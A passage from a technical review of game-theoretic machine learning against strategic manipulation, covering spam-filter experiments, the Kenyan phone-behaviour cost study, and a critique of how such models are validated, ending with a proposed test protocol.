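If several penalty weights are plausible, the learner can minimise its average error over them, as in the Bayesian games described earlier. When weights of 10, 1 and 0.1 are equally likely, training with a weight of about 0.52 gives the lowest average error, 1.10. Training with a weight of 1 gives an average error of 1.14, so averaging helps only slightly here.

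A simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives a more extreme case. Simulated people change three behaviours to raise their scores, and some find this ten times as easy as others. The researchers chose the numbers to show how standard methods can fail. Once people respond, the squared loss is 3,961 for ordinary regression and 1.9 for a model trained with the correct values for how hard these changes are.

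They then trained a model with costs twice too high that also ignored how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another. Its loss was 10.8, more than five times the correct model's but still a tiny fraction of ordinary regression's. Retraining this model twice on people's responses brought the loss down to 2.5. When they started from ordinary regression instead, the loss was 626 after one round of retraining and 8.4 after two. A rough estimate of the costs can therefore be a good starting point for retraining.

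### When a weak penalty helps the learner

A low γ hurts the learner only if the adversary's target is misleading. Suppose two records both have x = 1, their true labels are 1 and 2, and the adversary wants the model to predict exactly those labels. This could happen if the people who supply the data know the true labels and want the model to predict them.

Ordinary regression cannot tell the two records apart. Its best weight is 1.5, and its total squared error on unchanged data is 0.5. If people can change their inputs, they move in different directions because they have different targets, and the changed inputs reveal the labels. The learner's error becomes

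[(w − 1)² + (w − 2)²] / (1 + w²/γ)²

With w = 1.5, the error is 0.33 at γ = 10, 0.047 at γ = 1 and 0.0009 at γ = 0.1. The learner can reduce the error further by increasing w, because large weights make it easy for everyone to reach their target. At γ = 1, the error is 0.014 for w = 10 and 0.0002 for w = 100.

The error approaches 0 but never reaches it, because the numerator is positive for every w. Therefore, no best model exists for any value of γ. For any dataset, the error tends to ‖z − y‖² as the weights grow, so this problem can arise when the targets are close to the true labels. The sphere method described earlier then has no best model to recover.

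A learner can restore a finite solution by adding its own penalty on ‖w‖², but the problem on the sphere is then no longer ordinary least squares. The learner should also check how informative the adversary's targets are, because a very large ‖w‖ lets the adversary choose the predictions, which makes them very inaccurate if the targets are wrong.

### Checking γ against the changes it predicts

A simple way to check a proposed γ is to compute the adversary's best response and ask whether a real adversary would change that much. Brückner and Scheffer's spam experiment provides numbers for this check. They varied the adversary's penalty, ρ₊₁, which equals 2γ here, and kept the learner's penalty on its own weights fixed. The table shows the average number of words the simulated sender added to and deleted from each message.

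| ρ₊₁ | γ | Added to spam | Deleted from spam | Added to legitimate mail | Deleted from legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 8 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 32 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 128 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An analyst who sees spammers change about 16 words from one campaign to the next could start with γ = 32. At γ = 2, the sender would also edit about three words in every legitimate message, which is doubtful. Brückner and Scheffer note that most honest senders do not change how they write to get past a filter, though newsletter publishers may have to.

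The counts are probably sums of many fractional changes rather than numbers of whole words changed. Changing 1.7 whole words at γ = 512 would add about 870 units to the adversary's loss. Under the logistic loss, that would benefit the adversary only for a message with a spam score of several hundred. The predicted and observed counts can therefore match only roughly.

### Cross-validation

Machine learning practitioners usually set numbers like the penalty weight by cross-validation. They hold back part of the training data, train a model on the rest for each candidate value, and keep the value that gives the best predictions on the held-back part. Brückner and Scheffer did this separately for each method, dividing their 400 training emails into five parts and holding back one part at a time.

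All 400 emails came from the oldest 4,000 in the collection, so neither the training emails nor the held-back emails were written in response to the new filter. Cross-validation on such data measures how well a model predicts mail from senders who have not reacted to it.

In the two-record example, this procedure would reject every game-trained model, whatever the true γ is. On unchanged data, the naive model has an error of 0, compared with 0.03, 0.70 and 2.66 for the models trained for γ = 10, 1 and 0.1. With real data, the procedure may still select a moderate γ, because anticipating an adversary also discourages large weights and can reduce overfitting. The selected value then reflects how noisy the training data are and may have little to do with how hard it is to rewrite a message.

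Validating on simulated attacks doesn't show which γ is right, because the analyst has to pick a γ to generate the attacks, and the model trained for that same γ will tend to have the lowest error, as in each column of the table of errors. It is better to train on older records and validate on later ones, which include at least some real adaptation. But people were adapting to the filter in use at the time, and they may respond differently to a new one.

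### Fitting γ to observed changes

An analyst who has both the original and the changed version of a record can work backwards from the best-response formula. Suppose the adversary has moved the prediction a fraction f of the way to its target. Since f = α/(1 + α),

γ = ‖w‖² · (1 − f)/f

where w is the model to which the adversary responded. In the two-record example with w = 1, an adversary that moves the first prediction from 1 to 2, halfway to its target of 3, has γ = 1.

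The estimate is unreliable when the changes are small. A measured fraction of 0.10 gives γ = 9, while 0.05 gives γ = 19. Errors matter less near the middle of the range, where fractions of 0.4 and 0.6 give γ = 1.5 and γ = 0.67.

The target may also be unknown, and one record is not enough to determine both the target and γ. The move from 1 to 2 fits a target of 3 with γ = 1, but it also fits a target of 5 with γ = 3, because a heavier penalty can offset a more distant target. A second record with the same target can distinguish the two cases. If it starts at x = 2, it moves to 2.5 in the first case and 2.75 in the second.

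Ordinary records of spam or loan applications rarely contain such pairs. The analyst sees the message that arrived, not the one the spammer would have sent without a filter. Other things also change from month to month, such as the products spammers advertise. An experiment that varies the incentives at random can separate the response to the model from these other changes.

### Measuring costs in Kenya

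Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe an experiment of this kind in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi with the Busara Center, a research organisation, and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of how each person used their phone. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use similar data to decide on loans. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan at the time. The researchers mention a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules and then took $30,000 in a day.

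Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to their phone use. In the first stage, each participant received a randomly chosen offer each week. In control weeks, the payment was fixed. In other weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit. A few offers deducted money for a behaviour.

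The researchers assumed that each person maximises the payment minus a quadratic cost of changing their behaviour. For one behaviour, that is

βx̂ − ½c(x̂ − x)²

where β is the payment per action and c is the cost coefficient. This is the adversary with a linear loss from earlier, with γ = c/2 and a preference for high scores. The best response is to increase the behaviour by β/c. The offers were random, so the average change per cent of payment gives an estimate of 1/c.

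| Behaviour | c, in cents per squared action | γ | Predicted increase for 1 cent per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 0.018 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 0.019 | 27 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0.029 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| Outgoing call that nobody answers | 1.91 | 0.96 | 0.5 |

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists estimates for 64 behaviours. Texts were cheap to send and therefore easy to manipulate, while calls took more effort or money. Changing the average length of all calls by one second had a coefficient of about 3.1 million, partly because a second is a small unit and partly because people hardly changed it. The highest estimate, for the share of time a person spends near the research centre, exceeds 184 billion. An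 estimate this large means only that the experiment found almost no response.

Many of the estimates are imprecise. In a direct comparison of weeks with different offers, people sent 24.5 more texts for each additional cent per text, with a standard error of 16.1. The researchers could rule out that people ignored the incentives, but they could not measure most effects of one incentive on other behaviours, and they set those effects to zero.

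The experiment also tested whether the cost is quadratic, which would imply that doubling the payment doubles the change in behaviour. On average, people's responses were close to this pattern. They seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards, although few offers included deductions. In the appendix, the researchers conclude that a quadratic cost is a reasonable but imperfect approximation.

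Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The researchers call this ability γ, so a higher γ corresponds to a lower penalty weight.

Differences in manipulation cost between people matter more for prediction than the average cost does. If everyone has the same costs, the learner can cancel the uniform shift with a constant, as with the linear loss earlier. Errors remain when some people raise their scores more than others and the learner cannot tell who they are. A single γ leaves out this problem, which is the main one in this setting, and the researchers trained their model on a distribution of costs. If the people who manipulate most easily are also the ones the learner wants to select, manipulation can improve prediction by helping the learner identify them.

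### Putting the estimated costs to work

In the last stage, the app offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that a participant had some characteristic, such as a high income. Some participants faced a standard model trained with LASSO, which drops weak predictors and assumes that behaviour stays the same. Others faced a robust model that used the estimated costs. Each model used at most three behaviours.

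The standard income model deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, added 0.065 for each text received and added 0.625 for each call made. The robust model reduced the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents and dropped texts received. It introduced a deduction of 0.121 cents for evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate, and kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.542 cents.

Some participants saw only what the app was predicting, while others saw the full formula and a calculator for their earnings. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the model rewarded when the formula was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was visible. The best-response formula assumes that people know the model, and these results suggest that this assumption matters a great deal.

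The table shows the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) for all the characteristics together.

| Situation | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no incentive to manipulate | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Prediction for a visible formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual result, hidden formula | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual result, visible formula | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust model was slightly worse when nobody had a reason to manipulate and 11% better when participants could see the formula. For income alone, the errors were 3.68 and 3.48, but each model had fewer than 100 person-weeks of data, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

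Björkegren and colleagues also calculate what a lender would lose by publishing its formula. Publishing the standard model raised the error by 23%, while switching to the robust model and publishing that raised it by 9.3%. Both percentages are relative to the standard model's error of 3.78 when its formula was hidden. The robust model's own error was 3.71 when its formula was hidden, and publishing it raised that by 11%.

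The standard model's actual error was 4.64, well below the 7.78 predicted from the estimated costs. Participants may have manipulated less than predicted, or differed less from one another. The app also capped payments at 1,000 shillings, which the linear best-response formula does not account for. In effect, the robust model was built for a stronger adversary than it faced, but it still did better than the standard model.

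Two choices by Björkegren and colleagues may have made the robust model's advantage look larger than it would be elsewhere. They picked characteristics partly because the two methods gave different models for them, and they acknowledge in their appendix that such characteristics are likely to be unusually sensitive to manipulation. Before they had any results from this stage, they also set the assumed unexplained variation in costs high enough for the robust model to differ meaningfully from the standard one.

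### Estimating costs with less data

A lender with a model already in use can't observe how people would behave without it. Björkegren and colleagues show how to estimate that behaviour and the costs of manipulation together, if the lender varies its model at random. The results then depend more on the assumed form of the cost, because the lender has no unmanipulated data.

The method can also work if each person appears only once, as when people apply for a single loan. The researchers repeatedly drew one week per participant from their own data and averaged the resulting estimates. These averages had a correlation of 0.9987 with the estimates from the full data. But the costs range from hundredths of a cent to billions of cents, so a few enormous values could produce a high correlation even if the estimates for texts and calls were poor. A lender would also have only one such sample, so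 it couldn't average over repeated draws.

Random variation is harder to use against spammers. An email provider could give different mailboxes slightly different filters and watch how the incoming mail changes. But the provider would not want to publish the filters, and the Kenyan participants often moved in the wrong direction when they could not see the formula.

Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than running an experiment but much less informative. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers how a typical Kenyan smartphone owner would respond to payments for various behaviours. For seven behaviours used in the income and intelligence models, the highest cost implied by the survey was only about 1.5 times the lowest, compared with about 100 times in the experiment. The respondents did not foresee how much easier it is to send extra texts than to change other habits.

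Even these guesses might help in some cases. The behavioural model fitted to the experiment predicts an error of 3.64 if the published income formula is based on the survey costs, compared with 3.88 for the standard formula and 3.59 for one based on the measured costs. For intelligence, the survey costs gave no improvement over the standard formula. The researchers did not test the survey-based formulas on participants.

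## How to test whether the game-trained model predicts better

Researchers have tested in two ways whether a game-trained model predicts better than one that ignores the adversary. Some train on old data and score the model on data that real people produced later. This can show whether the penalty describes real change well enough to be useful, although data also change for reasons unrelated to any adversary. Others simulate an adversary, let it change held-out records under the assumed penalty, and score the model on the changed records. This shows how much the model gains if the penalty is right, but doesn't test whether the penalty is right.

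### Spam filters on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested their 2011 filters on four collections of email.

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An email service provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, plus spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The authors' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007, a public benchmark | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

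They sorted each collection by date and reserved the oldest 4,000 emails for training. From these they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, trained every method on them, and repeated this 20 times with new draws. They then split the remaining emails into 20 blocks in time order and scored each method on each block by its F-measure. This is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged messages that are spam and the share of spam that the filter flags. A filter with shares of 95% and 90% scores 0.92.

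For each block, a paired t-test compared each pair of methods across the 20 training samples. A method won the block if its score was significantly higher at the 5% level. Four collections of 20 blocks give 80 comparisons per pair. The table shows wins and losses for the game models. The Invar-SVM is an older worst-case method with a hard limit on the adversary's changes.

| Model | Against ordinary SVM | Against logistic regression | Against Invar-SVM | Against Nash model |
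|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic adversary | 69–6 | 57–5 | 30–18 | 16–14 |
| Stackelberg, linear adversary | 54–6 | 48–6 | 23–20 | 17–33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case adversary | 50–8 | 29–0 | 10–39 | 2–57 |
| Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 72–0 | 40–6 | – |

All four game models beat the two ordinary methods far more often than they lost. The worst-case Stackelberg model was the weakest of the four, which fits Brückner and Scheffer's objection that a zero-sum game prepares the learner for attacks nobody would make. But the Invar-SVM also assumes a worst-case adversary, and it beat the worst-case Stackelberg model 39 times to 10, so that assumption can't alone explain the Stackelberg model's weaker results.

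The paper's main result is that the Stackelberg model with a logistic adversary won more often than it lost against every other method. But it beat the Nash model by only 16 wins to 14, and the Nash model had the better record against the other methods. Over all opponents, the Nash model had 288 wins and 41 losses, and the Stackelberg model had 243 wins and 62 losses. The results support modelling the adversary, but they give little reason to think that a filter improves when the learner assumes that spammers see it before they write.

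The 80 comparisons are also not independent, because the same 20 trained models produce the scores for all 20 blocks of a collection. A model that suits one block will often suit the next, so the experiment is closer to four observations than to 80. Counting wins also doesn't measure the size of the difference.

On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the dataset's short time span, which left the training and test mail with nearly identical distributions. The theory predicts this result, since a model built to handle change should gain little when the two distributions are so similar. The same result would also occur if the game models were better at coping with drift of any kind.

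We cannot tell from the later mail which explanation is right, because its senders were adapting to other filters and also changing their mail for unrelated reasons. Better results on this mail show that a filter stays accurate for longer, which is useful, but they do not show how spammers would respond if a provider installed it.

### More training data and more recent training data

Brückner and Scheffer also varied the number of training emails from 50 to 3,200, using the service provider's collection. For every game model except the worst-case one, the lead over the ordinary methods shrank as the number of emails grew. An email provider has far more than 3,200 labelled messages, but the main experiment used only 400, a size that favours the game models.

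Extra emails from the same early period helped the ordinary methods catch up, even though those emails contain no information about what spammers did later. Part of the game models' advantage at 400 emails was therefore probably protection against overfitting.

The game models also took much longer to train. Brückner and colleagues report that the Nash models took up to 150 times as long as the corresponding ordinary method.

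The filters in both spam papers stayed fixed as time passed. In the mailing-list collection, a filter trained on mail from the start of the period classified messages sent up to seven years later. A real provider would retrain, and an ordinary filter retrained every month might well beat a game-trained filter from years before. Comparing those two would be a better test of whether a provider should use the game to train its filter.

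### The same mail in 2012

Brückner and colleagues used the same four collections to test two Nash models, one based on logistic regression and one on the support vector machine (SVM). Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression 59 times and lost 5 times. The Nash SVM beat the ordinary SVM 65 times and lost twice, and it slightly outperformed Nash logistic regression, with 30 wins to 22. The results on TREC 2007 were again close to a tie.

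The ordinary methods ranked differently in the two papers. In 2011, logistic regression beat the SVM 44 times to 6, but in 2012 the SVM won 40 times to 2. The Invar-SVM beat the SVM 64 times to 2 in 2011, but in 2012 the SVM won 30 times to 20. Both papers used the same mail, so the differences must come from how the researchers drew the training samples, tuned the settings or implemented the methods. The game models kept their lead in both papers, which makes the basic finding more credible. But such a large reversal between two standard methods is a reason not to read much into any single win count.

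In the 2012 paper, the researchers also tried to find the adversary's penalty weight from data. They trained on emails from the oldest 2,000, tuned on emails from the next 2,000 and tested on the rest. They expected the slightly newer tuning mail to show how spammers were adapting, but changing the weight had almost no effect on the F-measure for that mail, although it mattered a good deal on the test mail. They concluded that the weight is hard to estimate without labelled data from the period in which the filter will be used, and fixed it at γ = 4 for Nash logistic regression and γ = 1 for the Nash SVM. The same problem could arise with any validation set that is only a little newer than the training data.

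### Paying for insurance

Another experiment in the 2012 paper shows what the Nash model loses when nobody attacks. Brückner and colleagues trained both kinds of model on one set of 400 emails. They took a separate set of 400 and scored the models on it twice, once unchanged and once after a simulated sender had made its equilibrium changes. They repeated this 100 times per collection, with these average F-measures:

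| Collection | Unchanged mail: ordinary / Nash | Changed mail: ordinary / Nash | Break-even share of changed mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider | 0.957 / 0.924 | 0.912 / 0.925 | 72% |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.958 / 0.976 | 14% |
| Authors' mail | 0.961 / 0.944 | 0.903 / 0.912 | 65% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 / 0.979 | 0.955 / 0.961 | 14% |

These figures are for logistic regression. The last column, calculated from the rounded scores, shows how often the simulated sender would have to act for the two models to have the same average score. On the service provider's mail, the Nash model loses 0.033 when nobody changes anything and gains only 0.013 when the sender does, so it is better on average only if the sender acts most of the time. On the mailing lists, it loses little on unchanged mail and protects against attacks. The Nash SVM lost less on unchanged mail, at most 0.016,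 and on TREC 2007 it did slightly better than the ordinary SVM even when the mail was unchanged.

A real sender might do more damage to the ordinary filter than the simulated one did. The simulated sender made its equilibrium changes, which are the best response to the Nash filter, and the researchers scored both filters on the same changed mail. A sender who could see the ordinary filter would have targeted that filter's weaknesses.

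### Wine, medical costs and blog comments

Tests of the least-squares game use only simulated adversaries. The original datasets contain no manipulation and no targets, so the researchers made up both. The table shows the targets Wang and colleagues used in 2021, with a modest and a severe adversary for each dataset. The wine and medical settings follow Bishop and colleagues.

| Dataset | Records | The model predicts | Target, modest adversary | Target, severe adversary |
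|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 1,599 | quality score, 0 to 10 | true score, but at least 6 | true score, but at least 8 |
| Medical insurance | 1,338 | billed cost | true cost minus $100 | true cost minus $300 |
| Blog posts | 52,397 | number of comments | true number minus 5, but at least 0 | true number minus 10, but at least 0 |
| Residential buildings | 372 | sale price | true price plus 20 | true price plus 40 |

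Wang and colleagues ran the test for 40 values of γ between 0.001 and 0.75. For each value, they used tenfold cross-validation and let the simulated adversary change the held-out records before measuring the squared error. They compared the game-trained model with ridge regression and with a local solver for the 2011 formulation. They did not run the local solver on the blog data because it would have taken too long.

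The methods that find the global minimum had the lowest average error on all four datasets. Most results appear only as curves, but Bishop and colleagues give some figures for medical costs. With modest adversaries and γ above 0.4, their predictions were at least $45 more accurate on average than those of ridge regression. With severe adversaries and γ above 0.5, they were at least $120 more accurate. Bishop and colleagues also report halving the mean squared error in some experiments.

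Later papers add little evidence on accuracy. In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared the test errors of different solvers for the same game and found differences of about 0.05% at most. In 2026, Wei and colleagues measured only speed and agreement between solvers. Both papers show that faster solvers give nearly the same answers, but neither includes a model that ignores the adversary, so they don't show whether solving the game improves predictions.

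### Why the game-trained model wins on its own adversary

In these tests, the simulated adversary has exactly the loss, penalty and γ that the learner trained against. The game-trained model is, by definition, the linear model with the lowest error against that adversary on the training records. If the held-out records resemble the training records, it will nearly always have lower error on them too. Wang and colleagues call its low error unsurprising, since their methods are guaranteed to find the global solution.

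Running the test at 40 values of γ does not remove the circularity, because in each run the learner is given the γ that its adversary will use. Cross-validation holds back records, so it only checks whether the model generalises to new records. To check whether it generalises to new adversaries, the researchers would have to test it against adversaries it was not trained for.

Such a test can still expose a faulty solver or too small a training set, and it measures how much the learner stands to gain if its assumptions hold. If the gain is negligible even then, there is no point in going further.

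The invented targets cause a separate problem, because most of them reveal the value the learner is meant to predict. Each simulated insurance customer wants a quote a fixed amount below their true cost. When customers alter their records to get that quote, the changes reveal their true cost to the learner, as in the earlier example of two identical records.

With large enough weights, a model's typical error on the medical data is close to the gap between target and truth, $100 or $300, although true costs range from $1,000 to $63,000. Any learner that lets these customers choose their own predictions can reach this accuracy, which would be astonishing in a real insurance model. Real customers do not know next year's medical bills, and few would limit themselves to a $100 discount.

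This probably explains why Bishop and colleagues found that the game-trained model's advantage grew with γ, even though it shrinks in the two-record example, where a higher γ weakens the adversary and so reduces the damage. When γ is very low, customers pull the predictions of almost any model to within about $100 of the truth, which leaves the game-trained model little to improve. A higher γ gives the game-trained model more control over the predictions.

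The blog and building targets leak the true labels in the same way, except for blog posts with very few comments. The modest wine adversary's targets leak the label of every wine that scores at least 6. The severe adversary's targets leak much less, because the target is 8 for every wine that scores 8 or below.

### Knowing what the adversary wants

The learner needs a target for every training record, which Bishop and colleagues acknowledge is a disadvantage of their method. They assume a verified dataset that includes the providers' motives, but note that these often can't be known in advance. The choice of target can also be arbitrary. In a 2021 experiment on blog data, the adversary wanted the model to predict 5 or 10 fewer comments than a post would really get, but in 2022 Wang and colleagues used the same posts with an adversary who wanted 5 or 10 more, reasoning that media outlets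 want to look popular.

As a partial check, Wang and colleagues (2021) added random noise to the wine adversary's threshold, either Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 or uniform between −1 and 1. The global methods still had the lowest error. But in their game, the learner is given the target of every training record, noise included, so the check covers variation among adversaries without testing what happens when the learner has the wrong targets. Großhans and colleagues include that uncertainty in the model by giving the learner a prior over the adversary's goals, but the prior has to be roughly right.

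### What the reviewers doubted

NeurIPS published the paper by Bishop and colleagues in 2020 and also released its reviews. One reviewer found the model natural but its likely applications narrow. Another asked how to relate the error figures to the problem in a meaningful way, called the local solver's results "suspiciously bad", and asked whether Bishop and colleagues had run and tuned it properly. A third was impressed by the experiments but wanted more of them, and an analysis that went beyond linear regression. The main concerns in the meta-review were the narrow setting and the comparison with earlier work.

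The reviewer who had questioned the baseline wrote that the authors' response settled the concerns about the set-up and the experiments, but remained unsure how significant the results were.

Wang and colleagues reran the local method in 2021, and it again had a higher error than the global methods. Even a correctly tuned local solver can stop at a local minimum, as in the two-record example at γ = 0.1. Starting it from several points and keeping the best result would make it a stronger baseline.

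The question about the error figures was more important. The simulated customers were steering every prediction towards a point $100 from the truth, which changes how a gain of $45 looks. A reader who didn't know this would compare the gain with bills of thousands of dollars and find it modest and believable.

### A test protocol

The two-record example shows how much the choice of test can affect which model appears to predict better. The learner assumes that the adversary wants a prediction of 3 and has γ = 1, so it trains the model w = 0.626. The table compares this model's total squared error with that of the naive model, w = 1.

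| Test | Naive model | Game-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data | 0 | 0.70 |
| Assumed adversary: target 3, γ = 1 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Stronger penalty, γ = 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Weaker penalty, γ = 0.1 | 4.13 | 2.71 |
| Plain distance, 2 per unit | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Hard limit of 0.94 per record | 1.77 | 0.07 |
| Target 2 instead of 3, γ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Target 0 instead of 3, γ = 1 | 1.25 | 1.51 |

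Each model wins four of the eight tests, so it would be misleading to run only the test with the assumed adversary, where the game cuts the error by a factor of eight. In these tests, the game-trained model predicts well against an adversary who measures distance differently but badly against one who has a different target. If the adversary wants a prediction of 0, the naive model is the best possible linear model. Checking the targets may therefore deserve more effort than refining the distance measure.

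A fuller test of a game-trained model could go as follows.

1. **Split the records by date.** Train on the oldest, choose the settings on the next block and keep the newest for the final test. A random split puts old and new records in both parts and hides the change that the model is supposed to withstand.
2. **Score every model on unchanged records.** This gives the price of the insurance. In the example, the game-trained model gives up 0.70 when nobody acts and gains 1.10 when the assumed adversary does, so it pays off if the adversary acts more than about 39% of the time.
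3. **Score every model on the assumed adversary, using held-out records.** Compute a fresh best response to each model. The equilibrium changes in the 2012 spam test answered only the Nash filter, and the simulated adversaries in Benfield and colleagues' regression tests had optimised their changes against a single initial model.
4. **Change one assumption at a time.** Try penalty weights ten times higher and lower, another distance, a hard limit and different targets. Include some targets that carry no information about the true labels, such as the same target for every record.
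5. **Score every model on the newest real data, block by block.** Report the size of each difference as well as the number of wins, and use several datasets. The competitors should include an ordinary model with a well-tuned penalty on its weights and another that the tester retrains as new data arrive.

The final step still uses data from people who were responding to some other model. To see how people respond to the game-trained model, the learner has to deploy it, ideally to a random part of the population while the rest face the ordinary model, as in the Kenyan phone experiment. This is harder with spam. If a provider gives half its mailboxes one filter and half the other, spammers who send the same template to everyone will adapt to both filters, so the provider can't learn from either half how they would respond to one filter alone. The provider would get a cleaner comparison by switching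 all its mailboxes between the filters every few weeks, in random order, and leaving each filter in place long enough for spammers to adapt.
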